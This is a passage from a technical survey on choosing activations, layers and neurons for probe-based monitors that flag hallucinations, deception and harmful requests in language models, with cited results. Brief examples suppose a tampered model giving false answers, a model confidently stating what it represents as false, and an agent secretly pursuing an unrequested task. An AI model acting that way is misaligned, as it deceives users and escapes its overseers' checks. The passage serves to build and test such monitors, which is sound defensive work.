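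The derivation assumes diminishing returns (submodularity). Step 1 fails for the two coins because neither has any gain at the start. For activations, the formula therefore shows how estimation errors can build up, but it guarantees a result only if the developer has separate reasons to believe the score is submodular.

### Rules that compare sensors in pairs

Estimating a gain gets harder as the chosen set grows, because the probe has to read more numbers. Feature-selection methods often avoid this by looking at only two sensors at a time. The best-known is mRMR, for minimum redundancy and maximum relevance. It picks the candidate with the highest value of

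$$I(X;Y) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{X_j \in A} I(X;X_j),$$

which is the candidate's information about the target minus its average overlap with the sensors already chosen.

With one sensor in the set, the exact gain is

$$I(X;Y \mid X_1) = I(X;Y) - I(X;X_1) + I(X;X_1 \mid Y).$$

The mRMR rule leaves out the last term. If the two sensors are independent given the target, that term is zero and the rule gives the exact gain from adding the second sensor. With larger sets the rule is only an approximation, because the average ignores how the sensors already chosen overlap with one another.

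For the weapons and fraud sensors, the three terms are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.49 bits, which give the true gain of 0.60 bits after rounding. The mRMR score is only 0.12 bits because it counts the relationship between the two sensors as redundancy, even though that relationship makes them complementary. It still ranks the fraud sensor above a second weapons sensor, which scores −0.49. For the coins, the first two terms are zero and the last is 1 bit, so mRMR misses the pair. A rule that keeps the last term would find the pair once it had chosen one of the coins, but it would still miss the three-coin example.

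Whole layers pose a more serious problem. Their overlap $I(X;X_j)$ is as hard to estimate as the vector score, and it can be far larger than the information about the target. Suppose a candidate layer shares 200 bits about the wording of a prompt with another layer, but has at most 1 bit about whether an answer is false. The overlap then determines the ranking almost entirely. For a yes-or-no target, comparing the held-out losses of probes is easier and closer to what the developer wants. Pairwise rules are better suited to single neurons or learned features, where each term involves only two numbers.

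### The model's output as the first sensor

Most monitors already have access to the model's output, and perhaps also to the probabilities it gave each token. An activation sensor that only repeats this information adds nothing. Greedy selection can account for this by starting from a set that already contains the output, so that even the first activation sensor is chosen for the information it adds to the output.

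*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026), a later version of the study that shuffled labels to check a GPT-2 probe, measured how much difference this makes. The target was again the model's loss on the next token, and the controls were again the model's confidence (the probability it gave to its most likely next token) and the length of the activation vector. Across 14 models from six families, these controls removed an average of 60.3% of the probe's rank correlation with the loss, with a range of 43.8% to 75.8%.

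GPT-2 kept the most. Carmichael then added stricter controls for what else the output side might reveal.

| Controls | Rank correlation of the GPT-2 probe with the loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.514 |
| Confidence and vector length | 0.289 |
| The same, plus the entropy of the output probabilities | 0.211 |
| Confidence, vector length and a neural network trained on the final layer | 0.140 |

These are correlations, and a percentage drop in correlation is not the same percentage drop in mutual information. If the variables were Gaussian, a correlation of 0.514 would correspond to about 0.22 bits of mutual information, 0.289 to 0.06 and 0.140 to 0.014. The correlation falls by 44% when Carmichael controls for confidence and vector length, but the mutual information would fall by about 72%.

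In some models, very little of the correlation remained after the confidence control. It was 0.091 for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and 0.093 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, compared with 0.286 for the 1-billion version of Llama 3.2. Adding the final-layer network as a control reduced the 8-billion model's correlation to −0.002. In the models where Carmichael tried other layers or a nonlinear probe, neither recovered the signal. By comparison, Mistral 7B, which has the same width and the same number of layers and attention heads as the 8-billion Llama model, retained a correlation of 0.313.

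The difference can develop during training. Carmichael compared two Pythia models of different sizes, trained on the same data with similar methods. Early in training, the correlation after controlling for confidence was about 0.3 in both. By the end, it was 0.246 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.106 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, although the larger model predicted text better. A sensor that adds information beyond the output in one model may add little in a closely related one, so a developer should measure its gain again for each model.

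Even a small gain can be useful. With 20% of answers flagged on question-answering tasks, a probe trained only on Wikipedia text caught about one in eight of the errors that confidence monitoring missed. But the 60.3% figure may not apply to other targets. A model's loss on the next token is closely tied to its confidence because both depend on the same output probabilities. Confidence may be much less informative about deception, since a model can be confident while giving an answer it represents as false.

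### What activations add to a transcript

Gao's result from the first section, that an activation adds no exact information to everything that went into the model, has a counterpart for transcripts. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, shows that if $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $T$ for the text so far and $H$ for all the activations up to that point, then

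$$I(Y;H \mid \theta) = I(Y;T \mid \theta).$$

The two sides are equal because the text and the weights determine the activations, and the first layer's vectors identify the tokens in the text. A monitor with access to the weights could compute every activation by running the model on the transcript.

Activations can add exact information when the monitor does not know the weights. Suppose a company runs either a normal model or a tampered copy, with equal probability. Both would have written the same text so far, but only the tampered copy will make its next answer false. The transcript leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about whether that answer will be false, and an activation that differs between the two models removes it. *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2025) studies the related problem of whether different sequences of internal states can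 produce the same output tokens. If so, the internal state can change in ways that a user who sees only the text cannot detect.

Even with known weights, some facts are hard to find by reading the transcript. Denamganaï tested whether a hint in a prompt had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence from an activation in both Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Anyone with the text and the weights could get the same information by repeating the second run, but the activation was a much more convenient source for a monitor that could not rerun the model on altered prompts.

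The conditional score can also limit how much a new sensor could improve a monitor's accuracy. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, studied monitors that read a model's written reasoning as well as its prompt. For ideal monitors, they proved that reading the reasoning $Z$ in addition to the prompt $X$ raises accuracy by at most

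$$\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z \mid X)},$$

with the information in nats. The argument also works if $Z$ is an activation and $X$ is whatever the monitor already reads. A gain of 0.01 bits, or 0.007 nats, allows an improvement of up to 12 percentage points, so a small gain in bits does not rule out a useful one in accuracy. The actual improvement may still be zero.

Anwar and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why a real monitor falls short of the ideal. It may predict the model's behaviour badly from the reasoning, or it may judge that behaviour badly. Using the monitored model itself to predict the behaviour removes the first error but not the second. Similarly, a monitor with access to the weights can recompute the activations, but it still needs a probe or another method to interpret them.

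The developer should therefore condition on what the existing text monitor extracts from the transcript, rather than on the transcript itself. If $S$ is the monitor's score, $I(A;Y \mid S)$ can be positive even though the exact information that the activation $A$ adds to the full transcript and weights is zero. The developer can estimate this gain like any other, by treating $S$ as a sensor already in the set. If a better text monitor replaces the first, the gains change and the developer has to run the selection again.

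## Whether estimation error changes which sensors are chosen

A developer choosing sensors needs their scores in the right order, but the values can be wrong. An estimator that adds 2 bits to every candidate's score selects the same sensors as an exact calculation. InfoNCE compresses high values, as in the earlier example of sensors with 10 and 20 bits, but its upper limit is still higher for the 20-bit sensor, so the order can survive if the other errors are small. Errors change the choice only if they differ between candidates by more than the true gap in their scores.

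### When the bias cancels

The estimated score of sensor $j$ has three parts:

$$\hat S_j = S_j + b_j + \varepsilon_j.$$

Here $S_j$ is the true score, $b_j$ is the bias (the average error over many datasets) and $\varepsilon_j$ is the random error, which changes from one dataset to the next. Subtracting one sensor's estimate from another's removes any bias they share.

Two layers read at the same token position come close to this ideal. Each reading contains 4,096 numbers, and the developer can score both layers with the same estimator, prompts and target. For jointly Gaussian vectors, the bias of an estimate from sample covariances depends only on the vectors' lengths and the number of samples, so with a million samples both layers get the same 12 bits of bias calculated earlier. The random error is far smaller, about 0.004 bits for unrelated vectors, and a true gap of 1 bit would be easy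 to see.

The bias is proportional to the length of the sensor's vector, so it is only 0.003 bits for a single neuron scored against the same target. Bias therefore raises a layer's estimate by about 12 bits more than the neuron's, and even a layer unrelated to the target would usually score higher than a neuron that shares a few bits with the target.

With a yes-or-no label, the bias favours the neuron over the layer. An unpenalised probe with $d$ weights, trained on $N$ examples, has a held-out loss that is too high by roughly $d/2N$ nats when $N$ is much larger than $d$. This is 0.05 nats, or 0.07 bits, for 4,096 weights and 40,000 labels, and practically zero for a single neuron. Suppose the true values are 0.55 bits for a linear probe on the layer and 0.50 bits for the layer's best neuron. The layer would score about 0.48 bits and rank below the neuron, even though its true value is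 higher.

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, found this pattern in four language models that answered medical questions. They trained linear probes to predict hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported answers, using about 21,000 answers per model. In every model, a probe on 500 randomly chosen neurons did at least as well as a probe on the whole layer of 11,008 or 14,336 neurons. The 500-neuron probe had an AUROC of 0.807 for BioMistral-7B, compared with 0.769 for the whole-layer probe. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROCs were 0.859 and 0.815, respectively. The whole layer includes the 500 neurons, so it must contain at least as much information that a linear probe can use. A stronger penalty on the weights would probably have narrowed the gap.

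Whether such a result counts as an error depends on how the developer plans to build the monitor. If the monitor will use the same kind of probe, trained on the same number of labels, the layer's low score accurately predicts how well the monitor would do. The score becomes misleading if the developer later collects more labels or tunes the penalty better.

The bias can differ between two layers even when their activation vectors are the same length, because the activations may be spread out differently. In the earlier example of two classes that differ along one of 4,096 equally variable directions, a nearest-neighbour estimator gave nearly zero instead of the true 0.49 bits. Suppose a second layer has the same informative direction, but its activations vary a hundred times less in every other direction. The informative direction then determines which examples are neighbours, and the estimate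 is close to 0.49. The developer would strongly prefer the second layer, although the two are equally informative.

### Why the highest score is too high

Random errors can change the choice even if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose a developer compares five sensors. The best carries 0.52 bits of information about the label, and the other four carry 0.50 bits each. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02 bits.

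| Average over many repetitions | |
| --- | --- |
| How often the best sensor gets the highest score | 49% |
| Estimated score of the winner | 0.530 bits |
| True score of the winner | 0.510 bits |
| True score of the best sensor | 0.520 bits |

The developer picks the wrong sensor about half the time, but the average loss is only 0.01 bits because the alternatives are nearly as good. The chosen sensor's estimated score is too high by 0.02 bits, since a sensor is more likely to be chosen when its error is positive.

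The cost of choosing wrongly and the overestimate are related. Let $w$ be the winner and $*$ the sensor that is really best. The winner has the highest estimate, so $S_w + \varepsilon_w \ge S_* + \varepsilon_*$, which rearranges to

$$S_* - S_w \le \varepsilon_w - \varepsilon_*.$$

The left side is the loss from choosing the wrong sensor. Which sensor is best does not depend on the data, so its error $\varepsilon_*$ averages to zero. The average loss is therefore at most the average amount by which the chosen sensor's score is too high.

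The developer can therefore check the choice by scoring the winner again on fresh examples. If its score falls from 0.53 to 0.51 bits, the winner is probably no more than about 0.02 bits worse than the best candidate. The second measurement has its own random error, and the check can miss biases that differ between candidates, because fresh examples may reproduce them.

With only two candidates, the expected loss in mutual information from choosing the wrong one is at most 0.17 times the standard error of the difference between their estimates. The expected loss is largest when the true gap is about three-quarters of that standard error, because a mistake loses less when the gap is smaller and is less likely when the gap is larger. For the paired comparison in the section on yes-or-no labels, which has a standard error of 0.008 bits, the expected loss is at most 0.0014 bits.

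Adding candidates increases the overestimate, though slowly. If all candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score is too high by 1.2 standard errors for five candidates and about 4.7 for 524,288, the number of neurons in a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. With a standard error of 0.01 bits, the best of half a million useless neurons would appear to have nearly 0.05 bits. (These are averages for choosing one sensor, whereas the guarantee for greedy selection describes the worst case over several steps.)

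### Neurons ranked by mutual information

Gurnee and colleagues ran an early direct test in 2023. They used seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and more than 100 features of text, such as its language or whether a name belongs to an athlete. For each feature, they chose one to eight neurons by several rules, trained a new linear probe on those neurons, and tested it on held-out text. One rule scored each neuron by its mutual information with the label, using a nearest-neighbour estimate. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that the probe flags). The scores are averaged over all models and features, using the best layer for each.

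| Rule for choosing neurons | 1 neuron | 2 neurons | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 s |
| Difference between class means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 s |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32 s |
| Largest weights in a sparse probe | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 8 s |
| Search for the best set | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53 s |

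Mutual information did about as well as the difference between class means but took 110 times as long. With three or more neurons, both did worse than the last two rules, which consider neurons together and so can avoid redundant ones.

The experiment had little chance of showing an advantage for mutual information because Gurnee and colleagues, to save time, first reduced every layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference between class means. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, this removed 15 of every 16 neurons. The filter would remove an informative neuron whose class means are equal, such as the earlier example with middling values for one class and extreme values for the other. Even if it had passed the filter, the final linear probe could not have used it. The result therefore shows that estimated mutual information is a slower substitute for a difference in means when the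 monitor is linear. It provides little evidence about monitors with nonlinear probes.

Some targets also needed more than a few neurons. For example, probes needed about 1,024 neurons to tell true from false completions of factual statements with 90% accuracy in the best layer.

### Rules for choosing a layer

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, compared rules for choosing one layer of a language model. They trained a small neural-network probe on each layer at the last token of the model's answer, using 9,000 examples in most datasets. They then scored each rule by the AUROC of the probe on its chosen layer, measured on separate test data.

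Wang and colleagues call their effective rank rule information-theoretic. Effective rank is closely related to the matrix entropy described earlier. It is computed from singular values without using labels, so it is not mutual information. The rule that picks the layer with the lowest validation loss is the closest stand-in for usable information.

Two other rules choose a layer by its intrinsic dimension, which Wang and colleagues estimated with TwoNN. One chooses the layer with the highest estimate. The other, which they proposed, chooses the first substantial peak, meaning the earliest peak that isn't followed by a steady climb to a higher value within the next few layers, usually seven. They suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and that a later, often higher peak reflects the wording of the coming output.

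The table gives average AUROCs over five question-answering datasets and two summarisation datasets.

| Rule | Questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Questions, Mistral-7B | Summaries, Llama-3.1-8B | Summaries, Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective rank | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.592 | 0.701 |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
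| First peak of intrinsic dimension | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |

In question answering, the first-peak rule and validation loss performed almost equally well. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, the first-peak rule did better in six, worse in one, and had the same AUROC in three, presumably because both rules picked the same layer. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, validation loss had a slightly higher average AUROC (0.711 versus 0.706). Effective rank did much worse than either.

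The first-peak rule did better than the validation-loss rule in all four summarisation tests, by as much as 0.07, even though the validation-loss rule should come closest to measuring usable information. Sampling error may be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues computed the validation loss on 1,000 examples, or 800 for one summarisation dataset. If the losses vary as in the earlier paired comparison, the standard error of the difference between two layers is about 0.011 bits with 1,000 examples, which may be more than the true difference between neighbouring layers. Calibration may be another reason, since overconfidence raises a probe's loss but not its AUROC. Recalibrating each probe before comparing the losses, or ranking the layers by validation AUROC, might have reduced the first-peak rule's advantage.

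The success of the first-peak rule also shows that a badly biased estimate can still be useful. TwoNN's underestimates matter little here, because the rule only has to find the layer where the curve peaks. The rule needs no labels, but its main weakness is that it therefore picks the same layer for every target when given the same activations. There is no reason to expect that layer to be best for deception and harmful requests as well as for hallucinations.

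Changing the token position made a bigger difference than switching to any of the better layer rules. Wang and colleagues also tried reading the last token of the answer's first sentence instead of the last token of the whole answer. With the first-peak rule, this raised Llama's average on questions from 0.725 to 0.875, and Mistral's from 0.853 to 0.869. Llama often kept writing up to the length limit after it had answered, sometimes repeating or contradicting itself, while Mistral usually stopped. A developer who compares only layers at a fixed token position could miss a larger gain from changing the position.

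None of these rules uses a neural estimate of mutual information. There seems to be no published study that chooses a monitor's sensors with such an estimate and then tests the monitor, though one may exist. The closest test is in *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026), which studies models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It trains an InfoNCE critic on each layer with three random seeds and picks the layer with the highest average estimate. Using this layer gave better performance than using the deepest layer in five of six combinations of model and benchmark, and equal performance in the sixth.

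The rank correlation between the estimates and the layers' actual quality was at least 0.82 in four of the six cases, 0.72 in another and 0.36 in the last. The setting also favours a biased estimator, because the candidates are all layers of one model and the method treats them alike. The results suggest that a neural estimate can beat a poor default, but they do not show that it would beat training a probe on each layer.

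### Unstable neurons and stable detection

Different training data can change which sensors are chosen without much effect on the monitor. Suppose a layer has 4,000 neurons, and each one's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher for false answers than for true ones, with independent noise. The neurons are all equally good, so sampling error alone determines which 20 rank highest. The top 20 from two separate datasets would share 0.1 neurons on average. Yet any two sets of the same size would work equally well. A probe on any 100 of the neurons would have an AUROC of about 0.92, and a probe on any 200 about 0.98.

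Real neurons are not equally good and their noise is correlated, but Lee and colleagues found something similar. They gave three language models of about 7 billion parameters factual and hallucinated answers from three datasets and read the activations at the last token. Most of the signal was a single shift between the average activations of the two classes. Projecting onto the direction of that shift gave an average AUROC of 0.834, and removing that direction reduced detection to chance. The shift was spread over thousands of coordinates, which Lee and colleagues call neurons.

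They then used a sparse probe to rank the neurons and trained new probes on the highest-ranked ones.

| Neurons | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| All 3,584 or 4,096 | 0.950 |
| 200 selected | 0.933 |
| 100 selected | 0.919 |
| 50 selected | 0.896 |
| 100 random | 0.840 |

Only four of the top 20 neurons were the same in all five cross-validation folds, even though any two folds shared three-quarters of their training examples. Lee and colleagues calculate that the 200 selected neurons still reached 98.3% of the full AUROC. This percentage slightly overstates how much performance was kept, because chance alone gives an AUROC of 0.5. Of the AUROC above chance, the 200 selected neurons kept about 96%, while 100 random neurons kept 76%.

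The overlap of four in 20 across all five folds can also understate how much any two folds agree. If each of the first fold's top 20 neurons had an independent two-in-three chance of appearing in each other fold's top 20, about four would appear in all five. Any two folds could therefore have shared up to about 13 of their top 20 neurons.

When more sensors are chosen, selecting them by score can do slightly worse than picking them at random. In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) scored every neuron in the feed-forward layers of three models by how much its average contribution to the residual stream differed between prompts that led to true answers and prompts that led to hallucinations. They then selected as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions and trained a linear probe on them.

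| Input to the probe | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest-scoring neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Lowest-scoring neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Final-layer residual stream | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

Probes on the lowest-scoring neurons performed close to chance, so the scores did identify useless neurons. But the highest-scoring neurons came mostly from the later layers, and Derogar Odolou and colleagues suggest that many of them may carry overlapping information. A random set is more varied, which may explain its small advantage. If so, more precise scores for individual neurons would not have helped, because the selection rule does not account for redundancy.

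Selecting neurons helped more when fewer were monitored. Derogar Odolou and colleagues chose neurons on one dataset and tested sets of 4 to 256 on two others, comparing each set with 250 random ones from the same layers. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the selected neurons beat the random average at every size in all three models, with the largest lead in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, a set of only 817 questions that test common misconceptions, they beat the random average up to 64 neurons for Mistral and 128 for Llama, but at no size for Qwen. Vankadaru and colleagues found a similar limit for medical answers, where selected neurons clearly beat random sets below about 50 neurons, but random sets caught up by about 300.

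They also found that the best neurons changed with the token position. The top 50 at the end of the prompt and the top 50 at the first generated token shared at most about three neurons. The overall pattern of activations was still similar at the two positions, scoring 0.86 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical up to rotation and rescaling. A developer who wants to use a few neurons should therefore select them at the position where the monitor will read them.

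Neuron choices can be stable. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) used a sparse probe to find numbers inside BERT that distinguish AI-written from human text. They repeated the selection 15 times for each of six text generators, with different folds and random seeds, and chose 58 to 85 of 9,216 numbers on average. Two selections shared 67% to 76% of their combined members, compared with less than 1% for random sets. They had set the penalty and the sample size to make the selections as stable as possible, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy should expect less agreement. The selected numbers were also not essential, because replacing each with its average left the accuracy of a probe on all 9,216 largely intact.

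A changing list of neurons is poor evidence that a monitor is unreliable. Even when the list is stable, it is poor evidence that the model stores the information only in those neurons. To find out whether the changes matter, the developer can repeat the selection on several training sets and compare how well the resulting monitors perform on held-out data.

### Training probes on every candidate

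When labels are available, a developer can often skip the separate estimate and train a probe on every candidate. Lee and colleagues' method, LayerMix, trains a linear probe on each layer, scores each probe by cross-validated AUROC, keeps the five best layers and averages their probes' probabilities. The table compares LayerMix with other ways of choosing layers, with results averaged over the three models and three datasets.

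| Layers in the monitor | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Five layers with the largest Cohen's $d$, averaged | 0.943 |
| All layers, averaged | 0.944 |
| Best single layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.952 |
| Five layers with the best probes, averaged (LayerMix) | 0.954 |

Cohen's $d$ is the distance between the two class means divided by the spread within the classes, here measured along the line that joins the means. Converting this distance to bits with the formula for two Gaussian classes would leave the layers in the same order, so the third row compares a quick estimate of information with direct training. The layers chosen using the quick estimate were scattered, whereas those chosen using probe scores formed a block of neighbouring layers, and the monitor built on the scattered layers was 0.011 worse. The estimate's error probably differed between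 layers because the line between the means ignores how the activations vary in other directions, which a trained probe can use.

Averaging also reduces the harm from near-ties. On one dataset, layers 17 to 21 of Qwen2.5-7B all had cross-validated scores above 0.93. A developer who averages the probes from these layers does not have to decide which layer is best. The number of layers hardly mattered, since averaging three, five, seven or ten gave scores between 0.952 and 0.954. The gain over the best single layer was tiny, but that layer was chosen with hindsight, which a developer would not have.

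Averaging all the layers did worse than averaging five because weak layers had the same weight as strong ones. This is consistent with the earlier results, in which monitors did best with every layer, because those monitors learned how much weight to give each one.

The layer search used the same data as the final probes, so Lee and colleagues repeated it with a stricter form of cross-validation. The results changed by at most 0.010, which is small but almost as large as LayerMix's advantage of 0.013 over taking the middle layer. The models were also reading supplied answers, so the results may not hold for answers that models write themselves. In a pilot with 817 answers that a model had written itself, the direction learned from supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.477, about chance. The best layers could also differ for such answers.

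Scoring all the layers in the search took about 30 seconds on one graphics processor with 5,000 examples, and training the final five probes took another five seconds. Wang and colleagues needed about 30 seconds for neural-network probes on 32 layers and 10 seconds to estimate intrinsic dimension. In the digit-image tests described earlier, a full neural estimate of mutual information with a reliability check took about 17 minutes for a single pair of variables. The developer has to train a probe for the monitor anyway, so a separate estimate rarely saves work.

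A method based on an information measure can still rely on training probes. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, define how well a layer separates true from hallucinated text as the KL divergence between the two distributions of activations. But to choose a layer, they train a probe on each candidate and measure the share of hallucinations it catches at a 10% false-alarm rate. They use a statistical model of the results so far to pick the next layer to try. Their search started with three random layers and took five more steps, so it needed at most eight probes instead of one for every layer. This shortcut is worthwhile when each probe is slow to train, but for linear probes the full sweep already takes only about half a minute.

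## Whether the most informative sensor makes the best monitor

Even with exact estimates, the sensor with the most mutual information may not make the best monitor. Mutual information averages over all cases, but a monitor that interrupts users or calls in human reviewers has to work at a low false-alarm rate. It also has to work on inputs that may differ from the ones used to choose the sensor.

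### Two sensors with equal information

Suppose half the answers in a test set are deceptive. Sensor A reads high for 50% of the deceptive answers and for none of the honest ones. Sensor B reads high for 81.6% of the deceptive answers and for 18.4% of the honest ones.

A high reading from sensor A leaves no uncertainty. After a low reading, which happens in three cases out of four, the chance of deception is one in three and the entropy is 0.918 bits. The mutual information is therefore $1 - 0.75 \times 0.918 = 0.311$ bits. Either reading from sensor B is wrong 18.4% of the time, so the remaining entropy is 0.689 bits and the mutual information is again 0.311 bits.

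| | Sensor A | Sensor B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information on the balanced test set | 0.311 bits | 0.311 bits |
| AUROC | 0.750 | 0.816 |
| Error rate on the balanced test set | 25% | 18.4% |
| Deceptive answers caught, per 1,000 answers in use | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| False alarms, per 1,000 answers in use | 0 | 184 |

The last two rows assume that one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. At that rate, sensor B raises more than 200 false alarms for each deceptive answer it catches. If reviewers can tolerate a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, the developer has to ignore most of B's alarms at random, and B then catches only 4.4% of the deceptive answers. Sensor A still catches 50%. B scores better on both AUROC and error rate, so switching to either measure would make the choice worse.

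Sensor B could still be the better first stage of a two-stage monitor. Kramár and colleagues send a request to a language model only when their probe is uncertain. Their combined system made fewer weighted errors than the language model alone, and ran the language model on less than 10% of requests. If the second stage is reliable, a monitor that starts with B would send it about 18% of all answers and miss 18% of the deceptive ones. A monitor that starts with A would send it very few answers but miss half of the deceptive ones.

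Measuring the information at the real base rate helps. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, A provides 0.0052 bits and B provides 0.0014. But B would still score slightly higher than a sensor that caught 13% of deceptive answers with no false alarms, even though most reviewers would prefer that sensor.

*Inferential Moments of Uncertain Multivariable Systems* (2023) argues for choosing sensors by a different score, which is how much each one reduces the expected squared error of the estimated probabilities. On the balanced test set, A reduces this error by 0.083 and B by 0.100, so B ranks higher on this score too.

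A more direct approach is to make the score reflect how much harm false alarms do. Kramár and colleagues set their alarm threshold by giving false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5. With these weights, the average error is 4.5% for A and 18.4% for B. Another option is to fix the false-alarm rate and compare how many positives each sensor catches.

The choice of measure also matters for real monitors. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when an AI agent was secretly working on a task its user had not requested. With one large Qwen model as the agent, and at a false-alarm rate of 1%, their best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the relevant steps than a language model reading the agent's actions. The AUROCs were much closer. In one of the two test environments, the best were 0.987 for probes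 and 0.977 for monitors that read actions. However, the researchers set each threshold using the test data, so a threshold fixed in advance might give a different false-alarm rate.

### How loosely information fixes the error rate

Two classic inequalities limit how well or badly a sensor with a given amount of information can do. Let $P_e$ be the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve from the sensor, and let $h(p)$ be the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. For a yes-or-no target, Fano's inequality is

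$$h(P_e) \ge H(Y \mid X),$$

and the Hellman–Raviv bound is

$$P_e \le \tfrac{1}{2}H(Y \mid X).$$

According to *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013), Fano proposed his inequality in 1952, and Kovalevskij was probably the first to derive an upper bound, in 1965.

Fano's inequality holds because a classifier's guess and whether it is wrong together determine the label. Given the reading, the uncertainty about the label therefore equals the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong, which averages at most $h(P_e)$.

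Hellman and Raviv (1970) prove the upper bound in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*. If the probability of a positive given a particular reading is $p$, the best guess is wrong with probability $\min(p, 1-p)$. This is at most $h(p)/2$, so averaging over the readings gives the bound.

If the target is balanced and a sensor provides 0.311 bits of information about it, $H(Y \mid X)$ is 0.689 bits, and the error rate can be anything from 18.4% to 34.4%. Sensor B is at the lower limit. A third sensor, which reveals the label in 31.1% of cases and gives no information in the rest, is at the upper limit. Yet a monitor that raised an alarm only when this third sensor revealed a positive would catch 31% of positives with no false alarms.

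The two bounds show for certain which of two sensors has the lower error rate only when their information differs a lot. A sensor with 0.311 bits can have an error rate as low as 18.4%. Another sensor is certain to have a lower one only if its Hellman–Raviv bound is below 18.4%, which requires at least 0.632 bits.

Frénay, Doquire and Verleysen (2013), in *Theoretical and empirical study on the potential inadequacy of mutual information*, give an example in which the more informative of two medical tests makes more errors. The first test has 0.167 bits of mutual information and an error rate of 26.5%, and the second has 0.217 bits and an error rate of 31.4%. The first is positive for 71.3% of one class and 24.2% of the other, and the second for 37.3% and only 0.1%. The second test is therefore better for a monitor that must detect the first class with a low false-alarm rate, so choosing by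 mutual information is right here even though it increases the total number of errors.

Such conflicts with the error rate were uncommon in Frénay and colleagues' experiments. They generated a million random pairs of features for each of six artificial problems, and the more informative feature had the higher error rate in 0.2% to 4.6% of pairs. In 95% of those cases, the difference was at most 4.3 percentage points. Most conflicts involved similarly informative features. A developer comparing neighbouring layers will see more near-ties than random pairs contain, so conflicts may be more common, but each should raise the error rate only slightly. The experiments also used balanced classes and counted all errors equally, so they do not show how often the most informative sensor is the wrong choice when the false-alarm rate must be low.

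### The score belongs to the data

A sensor's mutual information with harm depends on the inputs used to measure it. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and 90% of the harmful ones are long but only 10% of the harmless ones are. A sensor that responds only to length then has 0.531 bits of information about harm. If harmful and harmless requests are equally likely to be long when the monitor is in use, the sensor has no information about harm, even though the first estimate was correct for the dataset. Topic and writing style can cause the same problem.

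A probe trained on one dataset may fail on another even if the sensor scores high on both. Suppose a sensor reads high for 90% of positives and 10% of negatives in one dataset, and the reverse in another. Its mutual information with the label is 0.531 bits in both, because mutual information does not depend on which reading goes with which label. But a probe trained on the first dataset would be wrong 90% of the time on the second.

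Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using mainly short prompts, and then tested them on longer ones. All the probes read the layer halfway through the model, a choice that did not depend on any score. The table compares a linear probe that averages over all tokens with the probe they selected for further experiments, which takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

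| | Linear probe, average over tokens | Selected probe, highest window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% |
| False alarms on short ordinary requests | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on very long ordinary requests | 0.5% | 1.2% |

The very long prompts contained whole code repositories and could approach a million tokens. A 100-token harmful request makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so averaging almost erases it. The selected probe read the same layer, so the layer contained the information. Ranking layers by their scores on short prompts would not have revealed the problem, and changing the layer would probably not have fixed it. A better probe design reduced the weighted test error from 0.064 to 0.025. Choosing the best of 100 random starting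 points for each design typically reduced it by only 0.003.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio tested how well probes for three behaviours transfer to new data. For each behaviour, they chose the layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct where a probe based on the difference between class means had the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training data. They then trained five types of probe on that layer. The table shows the type that did best on the new data.

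| Behaviour | Layer chosen, of 32 | AUROC, same type of data | AUROC, new data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 0.706 |
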